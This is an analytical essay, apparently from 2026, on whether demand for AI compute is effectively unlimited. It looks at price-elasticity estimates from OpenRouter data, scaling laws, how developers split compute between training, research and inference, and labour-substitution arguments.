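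This result depends on sellers passing on the full saving. In July 2026 OpenAI announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that it had made its models more efficient to run and was passing on the gains. It cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80 per cent and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20 per cent. Sol, the most powerful version, became faster but no cheaper. If efficiency improves tenfold and the price falls only fivefold, total compute rises only if 5^e exceeds 10, so the elasticity e must be above 1.43.

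Competition pushes sellers to pass on more of their efficiency gains through lower prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sellers can also cut prices without any gain in efficiency by accepting a lower margin. Each token then takes as much compute as before, so total compute rises at any elasticity above zero.

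The effect also depends on whether software or chips improve. Better software reduces the operations needed for each token, so the total number of operations can fall. Better chips make each operation cheaper, so people buy more operations whenever e is above zero, and the Jevons condition applies to electricity use instead. If chips became ten times as efficient in both cost and power, with e = 0.8, the number of operations would rise 6.3-fold while electricity use fell by 37 per cent. Two forecasters could therefore disagree about whether demand was growing if one counted H100-equivalents and the other counted gigawatts.

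### The price of a given capability

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a small difference in elasticity has a large effect on spending. If prices fell this fast for five years and nothing else changed, spending would rise 3.6-fold with e = 1.1 but fall by 92 per cent with e = 0.8.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found even faster price declines in some cases. They used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy tokens from hundreds of models. The lowest price of a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell roughly 1,000-fold in two years.

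But buyers were not paying less per token. Throughout 2025, the average price on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens, apparently because developers kept moving to better models. Closed models, which only their makers can license, mostly kept their launch price for as long as they were sold, and their successors usually launched at about the same price.

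*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) likewise distinguishes the price of a fixed capability from the cost of running the best models. The best models have become more expensive. Tunguz notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that Google's flagship price rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. By comparison, Luna cost $1.20 after the July cut.

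Epoch AI's figure of a 13-fold price decline applies to a buyer who needs the same quality every year, such as a firm that uses AI to sort invoices, but not to a software company that always buys the best model available. A forecaster who applies it to all buyers will overestimate how far the prices they pay are falling, and so will misjudge how demand responds, whatever the elasticity.

### Estimates from differences in price

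To estimate the elasticity, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model on OpenRouter but charge different prices. Each of their 32,539 observations covers one host, one model and one day. A comparison across all models gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is biased downwards because better models tend to cost more and attract more use. When they compared hosts of the same model, the estimate rose to 1.08. It was 1.11 once they also controlled for lasting differences between hosts and for daily changes in each model's popularity. The standard error of that last estimate was 0.22, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5.

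An elasticity for one seller overstates the elasticity of the whole market. Suppose two hosts sell 50 units each, and one cuts its price by 10 per cent and takes 10 units of business from the other. Its sales rise by 20 per cent, so its elasticity is about 2, but total use is still 100 units. An elasticity for a single model has the same problem, because the model can take business from other models. On OpenRouter, part of the response to price comes from the platform's software rather than from customers, because the software considers price when it chooses a host.

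For this reason, Demirer and colleagues take their elasticity estimate of just over 1 as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. The whole market's elasticity should be substantially lower. A 2026 journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis uses only OpenRouter data, and its abstract includes the thousandfold fall in price but no elasticity estimate.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student study at New York University, used 27 weeks of data on 53 models, from August 2025 to February 2026. The prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk grouped the models into 20 products, such as one developer's flagship models or its cheap ones. The average price of a product changed more, though partly because customers switched between the models in it. To separate the effect of price from that of popularity, Lisk predicted price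 from the number and quality of competing products.

Lisk estimated an elasticity of 0.78, assuming that the potential market was twice the use observed on OpenRouter. With a market 1.5 times observed use, the estimate was 1.10. The choice between these assumptions, which no data could settle, determined whether the estimate was above or below 1.

Lisk's model also implies how total use would respond if all prices fell together. Multiplying its price coefficient of 0.211 by the half of the market assumed to lie outside OpenRouter gives a market elasticity of only about 0.1. This illustrates the gap between the elasticity of one product and that of the whole market, but it is a poor estimate of market elasticity. Lisk fixed OpenRouter's share of the market at one half in every week, so the data could not show the market growing when prices fell.

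The largest of these datasets comes from OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses records of more than 100 trillion tokens to compare how much developers used models with what the models effectively cost. PaperAgent's summary, *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, overstates the sample tenfold and describes the price elasticity as surprisingly low. But the study is observational, and expensive models are often better, which can make demand look less sensitive to price than it is. The same problem lowered the simplest estimate by Demirer and colleagues to 0.55, and a larger sample doesn't remove it.

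### What happened when prices fell in 2026

Large discounts come closer to an experiment. OpenRouter sold Terra and Luna at half price from 27 July to 14 August 2026, and OpenAI cut its own prices for both models from 30 July. Together, these cuts made Luna 90 per cent cheaper and Terra 60 per cent cheaper for most of the period. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and that of Terra 5.6-fold. Use of Sol, which launched on the same day as the others but was not discounted, rose only 1.1-fold.

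If Sol shows what would have happened without the price cuts, the elasticity was about 1.1 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra. These are again elasticities for single models. The two models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose by 7.1 percentage points, while competitors outside OpenAI lost 5.3 points, equal to about three quarters of that gain.

Even this doesn't show how much of the use was new. Shares add up to 100 per cent, so a model can lose share while its use stays the same or grows. Token use at most other developers rose during the discount.

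Figures for the whole platform avoid the problem of switching between models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), paid token use rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price fell by 83 per cent. OpenRouter measured an elasticity of 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November. In the latest four weeks, token use was 39 per cent higher than in the previous four, while spending was about the same, which implies an elasticity of 1.

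The growth of spending has fallen to about zero. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, takes this to mean that the elasticity is approaching zero, but if the elasticity were zero, customers would not have used more tokens when prices fell.

OpenRouter's measure is not the elasticity of a demand curve, though, because the mix of tokens changed along with the price. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79 per cent of tokens in November to software agents, compared with 19 per cent in December 2025. An agent resends its earlier instructions and results to the model at every step of a task, and the host can cache much of this text so that the model need not process it again. The average output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token.

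An elasticity calculated from total token use and average price can mislead. Suppose a developer buys one output token for 28 cents. The next month, the developer runs an agent that uses one output token at the same price and 27 cached tokens at 1 cent each. Token use has risen 28-fold and the average price has fallen by 93 per cent, to just under 2 cents. These totals imply an elasticity of about 1.25, although no seller has changed a price. Cached tokens also need much less computing than output tokens, so compute has grown far less than 28-fold.

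Developers also moved to cheaper models. Open-weight models processed 31 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens at the start of December 2025 and 78 per cent in late November 2026, while closed models still accounted for almost three quarters of spending. OpenRouter suggests that customers may have begun to manage their AI costs more urgently.

Tunguz (2026) reports a similar gap between tokens and spending in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*. In a panel of businesses tracked by Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, token use rose 11.1-fold while spending rose 4.7-fold. Spending rose in both datasets over the full period even though tokens got cheaper. That fits the claim that lower prices increase spending, but it would also happen at an elasticity below 1 if enough new customers arrived.

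### Slow responses and better models

Buyers need time to respond to a lower price. A company may have to choose a use for AI, connect it to its software and check the results before it buys many tokens, so a comparison of daily prices misses most of its response. For this reason, Demirer and colleagues accept that the paradox could hold over longer periods. That would be consistent with the large growth in token use across the industry.

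OpenRouter's discount provides weak evidence of this. When it ended, the prices of Luna and Terra doubled, but over the next six days customers used 38 per cent more of the models' tokens per day than during the discount. If the demand curve had stayed fixed, use would have fallen. Only about 32 per cent of the customers who had tried the models continued to use them, so those who stayed must have been much heavier users than average. However, six days is a very short time, and short discounts can exaggerate the lasting response to a price change because customers bring forward work that could have waited.

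Better models also increase demand, but they do it by shifting the demand curve, so that people want more tokens at the same price, whereas a price cut moves buyers along the curve. If no model can reliably check a building's structural plans, engineers won't buy tokens for that task at any price. Once a model can, they may buy millions at the old price, and in the toy formula A rises while p stays the same. An analyst who attributes all of that growth to falling prices will overestimate both the elasticity and the effect of the next price cut.

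Demirer and colleagues looked for such shifts around the launch of new models in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not among the most capable models, seemed to attract new use. Total token use rarely jumped when a model came out, with xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 the main exception. This gives little support to the idea that each new model immediately causes a large increase in demand. Better models could still have a large effect over time, since total use was rising steeply throughout and developers may take months to build products around a new capability.

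The shortage claim depends on all of these effects. Let h be the amount of AI work that one unit of compute can do, and c the cost of that unit. A unit of work then costs c/h, so buyers want A·(c/h)^(−e) units of work. Dividing by h gives the amount of compute they want, A·c^(−e)·h^(e−1). Once any initial backlog has gone, a shortage can last only if this amount grows at least as fast as supply.

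Suppose supply grows 2.25-fold a year, the rate in the AI 2027 forecast. Suppose also that the 13-fold annual fall in the price of a given capability comes from a 1.3-fold fall in the cost of compute and a tenfold improvement in software, a split chosen only for illustration. The table shows how fast A, the general level of demand, must then grow to keep pace with supply.

| Elasticity e | Required growth in A per year | Over five years |
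|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.9× | 200× |
| 1 | 1.7× | 16× |
| 1.1 | 1.3× | 4× |

New users, new uses and better models have to raise demand fourfold in five years if the elasticity is 1.1 and 200-fold if it is 0.8, on top of the response to lower prices. Both elasticities are within the 95 per cent interval of Demirer and colleagues' estimate, and the elasticity of the whole market may be lower still.

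The gap narrows if buyers keep choosing models that need more compute, as they seem to have done in 2025. At the extreme, they use all of the software improvement to run more demanding models, so the work done per unit of compute stays the same. A then has to grow about 1.8-fold a year with e = 0.8 and 1.7-fold with e = 1.1. In that case the elasticity hardly matters, and the forecast depends almost entirely on whether people will keep finding work that justifies the cost of running more demanding models.

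## Why do AI developers keep wanting more compute for training and research?

AI developers use a great deal of compute for purposes other than serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. A forecast that counted only customer use would therefore have missed more than two thirds of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure.

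### The scaling law

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers measure how well it does this by its loss. To calculate the loss, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4 has a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's internal test, meaning it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 per cent. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47 per cent.

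Loss falls in a regular way as developers add compute, model size and data. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes this relationship as a power law. In its simplest form it is

L = E + k·C^(−a)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest, k·C^(−a), is the reducible loss, and the exponent a determines how fast it falls.

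If a = 0.05, for example, cutting the reducible loss by 10 per cent takes (1/0.9)^20, or 8.2, times as much compute. Cutting what remains by another 10 per cent brings the total to 68 times the original compute, and halving the original reducible loss takes about a million times.

An exponent of 0.05 seems reasonable, based on figures from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives the losses of four models, each trained with roughly ten times the compute of the one before. On a private collection of code, the three steps cut the loss by 10, 9 and 4 per cent. The first step implies an exponent of about 0.045 if all the loss is reducible, and a higher one if some of it is irreducible. The loss fell faster on mathematical reasoning.

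### How much training is worth buying?

In the formula, L keeps falling however large C becomes, but a developer still has to decide whether the next improvement is worth its cost. Suppose that a training run costs $100 million and that each 10 per cent cut in reducible loss would earn the developer $20 billion. The first cut would raise the cost of the run to $820 million and the second would raise it to $6.8 billion, so both would earn more than they cost. The third would raise it to $56 billion, which is far more than the cut would earn.

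The best budget is between the last two figures. If every 8.2-fold increase in compute, C, earns another $20 billion, total earnings grow as 9.5·ln C, in billions of dollars (9.5 is 20 divided by the natural logarithm of 8.2). One more unit of compute earns 9.5/C, and the developer should stop buying when this falls to the price of a unit, p. By then it has spent p·C, or $9.5 billion, on training.

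The amount the developer spends doesn't depend on the price of compute. If chips became ten times cheaper, the developer would still spend $9.5 billion and buy ten times as much compute, so the price elasticity is exactly 1. The scaling law therefore supports unbounded demand only in the weakest sense, that more compute would always be of some use. It doesn't show that developers will pay for all the compute that chip makers can deliver. They would do so only if the value of each further improvement kept rising or compute kept getting cheaper.

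### Data, experiments and AI researchers

The simple formula also assumes that a developer can always find more text. A larger training run normally combines a larger model with more data, and each reduces a different part of the loss. If half of the reducible loss came from too small a model and half from too little text, a developer with no more text could never remove the second half, even with an infinitely large model. A shortage of data would therefore limit useful compute well before the loss reached E.

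Developers can use compute to make more data, though. Dean estimated in AI 2027's compute forecast that OpenAI used about 20 per cent of its compute in 2024 to generate synthetic data, which is text that models write to train other models. He guessed that GPT-4o had to produce about 16 tokens for each one good enough to keep. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per model parameter, and training on one takes about 6. If the two models are the same size, making the data at that rate would take about five times as many operations as training on it. So a shortage of text can raise the demand for compute, as long as the synthetic text is good enough to learn from.

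Better data can also save compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public recipes and collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data cut the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, while better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the proportions may differ in frontier models.

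Discovering these improvements takes experiments. A team with a new training method usually tries it on small models and then on larger ones before committing to a full run. Dean estimated that experiments used only 4 per cent of the leading developer's compute in 2024, but expected them to use 35 per cent by the end of 2027. He also expected the company's total compute to grow 60-fold, so its compute for experiments would rise from 10,000 H100-equivalents to more than 5 million.

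The increase depends on AI systems taking over research. Dean thought that running the AI researchers would take only 6 per cent of compute. They would come up with ideas much faster than people do, and the company would then be short of chips to test those ideas. A company might well run more experiments even if very good researchers chose them better and needed fewer, because each experiment would be more valuable.

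AI already contributes to this research. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. The threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, thinks Anthropic has already passed it. This evidence is about the speed of research and doesn't show how many more chips the AI researchers need.

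### Rivalry

A developer may also want more compute because its competitors have more. In a simple model, two developers compete for a market worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. Each does best by spending V/4. With five developers, each spends less, but their combined spending rises from 50 to 80 per cent of V.

Cheaper compute doesn't reduce spending in this model. If the price halves, every developer buys twice as much and no one gains an advantage. No developer can safely stop at an AI model that is good enough, because customers will compare it with competitors' models. But spending does have a limit, since no developer will spend more than the prize is worth.

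According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", so that AI systems improve their successors, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A filing written for investors is not neutral evidence, but Anthropic's spending is consistent with it. However, at least one rival was willing to give up some of its compute for money. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

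Developers could also agree to limit their training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly as a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki proposed that companies commit not to go below certain losses until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's record and listed drawbacks, including that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from attempting tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Such a limit might therefore change how developers use compute more than it reduces how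 much they want.

### How developers divide their compute

Dean's projections for the leading developer are the most detailed of their kind, though he calls them a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
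| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean's figure of 28 per cent for serving customers in 2026 fits Anthropic's "less than a third" well. The comparison is rough, because Dean had OpenAI in mind and counted chips, while Anthropic's figure is a share of spending. Anthropic's total for research and development also doesn't separate training runs from experiments.

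Dean seems to have given the largest training runs too large a share of compute. Dean expected a run of 4×10^27 operations to finish by February 2026, but the highest estimate for any model in Epoch AI's database is 9.4×10^26. Our World in Data reports this estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest, so someone may have trained one with more compute.

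Even so, a run of that size would use only a small share of a leading developer's annual compute. Under Dean's assumptions of 16-bit H100 speed and 30 per cent utilisation, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.6×10^28 operations in a year. GPT-6 Astra's training would have taken 6 per cent of that, or about three weeks of the whole fleet. The rest was available for other models, experiments, synthetic data and serving customers, so a forecast based only on the largest training runs will miss most of what a developer does with its compute.

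### Trading training against inference

Developers can partly choose how to split compute between training and inference. They can train a small model on much more text than usual, which takes more compute in training but less for each answer. Or they can use less compute in training and let the model reason at length before it answers.

Reinforcement learning also adds to the demand for compute. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at each task, so this stage of training requires a great deal of inference. o3 also reasons before it answers, so it needs more compute for each request.

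A toy calculation shows why forecasters can't simply estimate training and inference compute separately and add them. Let T be the compute used to train a model and Q the number of tasks customers will give it. Suppose ten times as much training compute cuts the compute needed for each task to a tenth, so a task takes B/T, where B is a constant. Total compute is then T + Q·B/T, which is smallest when T = √(Q·B). At that point, the developer uses equal amounts of compute for training and inference.

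Suppose training and inference each start at 1 unit of compute, and the number of tasks then rises 100-fold. A forecaster who held training fixed would predict 1 unit for training and 100 for inference. The developer would do better to train ten times as much, which would cut inference to 10 units and bring the total to 20, so the forecast would be about five times too high. Real trade-offs are less favourable than this and work only over a limited range. But in general, the more people use a model, the more reason its developer has to use extra compute in training to reduce the compute needed to run it.

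### Does better software reduce the compute developers want?

Developers have used more compute to train notable models even though algorithmic progress lets them reach the same performance with less. Our World in Data finds that the compute used to train these models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly three- to fourfold a year. If developers had only wanted to match their existing models, they would have needed much less compute each year.

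Magic is a small example of the same behaviour. The company says it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million on a better model. But growth in investment could explain much of the wider trend, so the rise in both efficiency and compute doesn't prove that one caused the other.

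In theory the effect can be positive or negative, depending on the value of better performance. The table extends the earlier calculation to a tenfold improvement in algorithms, again with a = 0.05 and a fixed price per unit of compute. "Effective compute" means actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

| What the developer values | Compute wanted after a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|
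| Reaching one fixed level of performance | 0.1× |
| Every equal cut in loss, by the same amount | 0.9× |
| Every equal percentage cut in reducible loss, by the same amount | 1× |
| Performance whose value rises 1.6-fold with each tenfold rise in effective compute | 1.8× |

The table leaves out that some algorithms work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves about 10 per cent in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Discoveries like that give developers a reason to train bigger models, even if a smaller model would have satisfied them before.

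OpenAI's record of pretraining loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from the company's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. With a fixed scaling law and steady growth in compute, each year's fall should have been slightly smaller than the last.

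It is hard to tell how much of the acceleration came from better algorithms. At the new rate, the loss would fall from about 0.9 to 0.744 in a year. If all of the loss is reducible and the exponent a is 0.05, that requires 45 times as much effective compute. OpenAI's actual computing power has grown about fourfold a year, so better algorithms and data would have to supply the remaining factor of 11. If a is 0.1, the total needed is only 6.7, and they would have to supply less than a factor of two. But if 0.3 of the initial 0.9 is irreducible, the total needed with a = 0.1 rises to 20. Raschka wishes that OpenAI had also plotted the loss against training compute, which would help to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute.

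In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, it then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, using compute it had built up in the meantime. This fits the long flat stretch in the record. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar losses. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is partly a one-off recovery, and extending it for several years would overstate algorithmic progress. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement.

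Demand for compute depends on how valuable the next reduction in loss will be. Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. With a = 0.05 and no irreducible loss, going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about seven times the effective compute. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a developer could reach 0.69 in that time with 2.3 times the chips. A company that could not have afforded seven times the chips might then buy 2.3 times as many. After reaching that loss, it would need fewer chips to repeat the result, and would buy more only if the next goal looked equally attractive.

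The scaling law doesn't show whether a lower loss will make a model more useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A forecaster can therefore estimate the compute needed for a given loss fairly well, but can only guess what developers will pay to reach it.

### Growing faster than the world's compute

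Frontier developers can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows, because they still use only part of that total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to open models, cloud customers and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the world's total grew threefold.

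AI companies can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world total for long. If two companies start with a fifth of the total and their compute grows a third faster than the world's, they will have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and more than 80 per cent after five. They could then grow only as fast as the total. According to Epoch AI, for their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

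Money may become a limit sooner. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. If the company had no revenue, that would cover more than three years of compute spending at the current rate, but only about 15 months if spending kept growing fourfold a year.

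Anthropic has also promised to buy far more compute than it uses today. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lowest of several totals, which is 14 times the company's current annual spending. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, or 20 times current annual spending. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers have made no such promises and can leave at any time. If sales disappoint, Anthropic can cut its research, but it would still have to pay for much of the compute.

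## How much compute could the use of AI absorb?

A developer's research spending pays off only if customers use the resulting models. The compute this use requires is the product of four numbers: people or agents at work, tasks per person or agent, tokens per task, and operations per token.

Epoch AI's figures for ChatGPT in about September 2025 allow a worked example. Users sent roughly 4 billion messages a day, which covers the first two numbers. If each message took 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, that made 16 trillion tokens a day. GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, probably needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, so ChatGPT used between 1.6×10^24 and 9.6×10^24 operations a day. OpenAI's inference chips could perform about 10^25 operations a day.

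### Which of these numbers have a ceiling?

Population and attention limit how much AI output people can read. There are about 8 billion people on Earth, and roughly 1 billion of them do knowledge work. Epoch AI puts the speed of human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a billion knowledge workers read AI output at that speed all day, they would read an average of 2.8 billion tokens a second over 24 hours. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could have produced about 6 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 on medium-length requests. So people who read everything their chatbot writes can't create much demand for new chips, unless the models get bigger or reason for longer before they answer.

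Agents avoid this ceiling because people don't read most of the text agents produce. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10 per cent of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes one developer, Steinberger, who ran 100 agents, each costing about $13,000 a month.

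Tasks can also get longer. Johnston and colleagues found a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual Codex users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

As long as agents need supervision, human attention limits how many of them people can use. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If checking an agent's daily output takes half an hour, one person can manage at most 16 agents in an eight-hour day. Companies can raise that limit by having agents check one another, but only as far as the companies trust those checks.

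There is also no natural limit to how many times AI can attempt the same task. A programmer can have ten agents try to fix the same bug and keep the version that passes the tests. But the benefit of another attempt falls quickly, so the programmer may not want to pay for one even if it would still help. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the first adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a fix and the tenth adds about 1.2.

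The number of operations per token depends on the size of the model and the length of the text it has to take into account. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes at least 64 billion operations. GPT-5 may need up to nine times as many. Developers can keep building larger models, but customers have to find them worth the extra cost.

### The labour argument

The usual reason for expecting enormous demand is that AI competes with human workers on price. Epoch AI gives the example of an hour of debugging, which costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and would cost $1 to $10 if GPT-5 could do it. An employer with that choice would give all such work to AI, so the market for AI would be all of that work, not just what companies now spend on software.

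In a demand curve based on wages, demand for AI labour jumps when its price falls below the wage. If engineers cost $60 an hour, employers buy no AI labour at $70 and switch completely at $50. The elasticities that economists have measured on OpenRouter are for jobs in which people already use AI, so they are little help in predicting how demand will change when AI becomes good and cheap enough to take over a new job.

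A billion knowledge workers work about 2 trillion hours a year. If AI companies earned $1 to $10 for each of those hours, they would take in $2 trillion to $20 trillion a year, at least twice what Dean expected the world to spend on AI data centres in 2027.

Growth could also fund further growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, point out that an economy can't quickly produce more people but can invest its output in more AI workers, who produce more output to invest. They estimated that the hardware to match one human worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, their model gives economic growth above 30 per cent a year if people save at least a fifth of their income.

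The argument depends on AI doing the work well enough. When the Center for AI Safety first tested agents on a set of real freelance projects, the best one completed 2.5 per cent of them to a paying client's standard, according to the centre's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. AI is quickly taking over more work, but its market is still far from covering all knowledge work.

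### How many digital workers could the world run?

Epoch AI estimated that in about September 2025 OpenAI had enough hardware to run 7 million digital workers on tasks that AI could already do. It combined ChatGPT's usage with the capacity of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI probably used for inference, and estimated that GPT-5 generated 19 trillion tokens a day. If a day's work is measured by the speed of human thought, it takes 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. On that basis a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million workers.

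Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million combines the two approaches and has a 90 per cent interval of 400,000 to 300 million. The world's workforce is about two orders of magnitude larger than the central estimate. Even if AI could do every job, OpenAI had only enough chips to replace a small part of the workforce.

The same figures can be used to estimate how many chips would be enough to do all of the world's knowledge work. Seven million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents is about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, so a billion workers would need 69 million. Taken literally, this central estimate means that the 100 million in Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 would be enough, with almost a third left over for training. The interval runs from 1.6 million H100-equivalents to 1.2 billion, though, so the estimate shouldn't be read as a forecast. It is still a reason to doubt that the labour argument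 makes demand inexhaustible.

*Compute as People*, a blog post, estimates from the cost of AI on software tasks that half an hour on an H100 equals an hour of expert work. The 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 could therefore do 8 million hours of work every hour. The post compares this with a billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI could add about 1 per cent to that workforce. But chips can run all day and people work about eight hours, so the figure should be 24 million workers, or 2.4 per cent. Each H100-equivalent then does the work of six people, and a billion digital workers would need about 170 million H100-equivalents.

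The post also projects that there will be enough compute to automate 10 per cent of knowledge work in 2026 and all of it in 2027 if the cost of inference keeps falling tenfold a year. After that, demand for chips could keep growing only if cheaper inference led people to find much more work for AI than humans do today, as in the Jevons paradox. This may well happen, since companies that could never afford a second team of engineers might pay for one at a tenth of the price. But we can't estimate how much of this new work there will be from the size of the present workforce.

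### Restrepo's model

The economist Pascual Restrepo offers a theoretical reason why extra compute might never lose its value. In the model of Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, either people or computers can do each kind of work. Work that takes one unit of human time takes α units of compute, so the amount done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour and Q the compute assigned to it. The economy's output depends on the amounts of all the different kinds of work.

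Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can keep growing only if people do more and more of it or value it without limit. Producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it.

The model's two main premises are that AI eventually becomes able to do every kind of work, including physical work and work that depends on human contact, for some finite amount of compute, and that the world's compute grows without bound. From these premises, Restrepo proves that the economy will eventually automate all bottleneck work, after which output grows at the same rate as compute.

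A toy economy shows why automating the last bottleneck matters. It has 100 workers and two tasks, and its output is √(X₁·X₂), so both tasks are essential. In one version, compute can do only the first task, and people must do the second. In the other, compute can do both. Wherever compute can do a task, α = 1.

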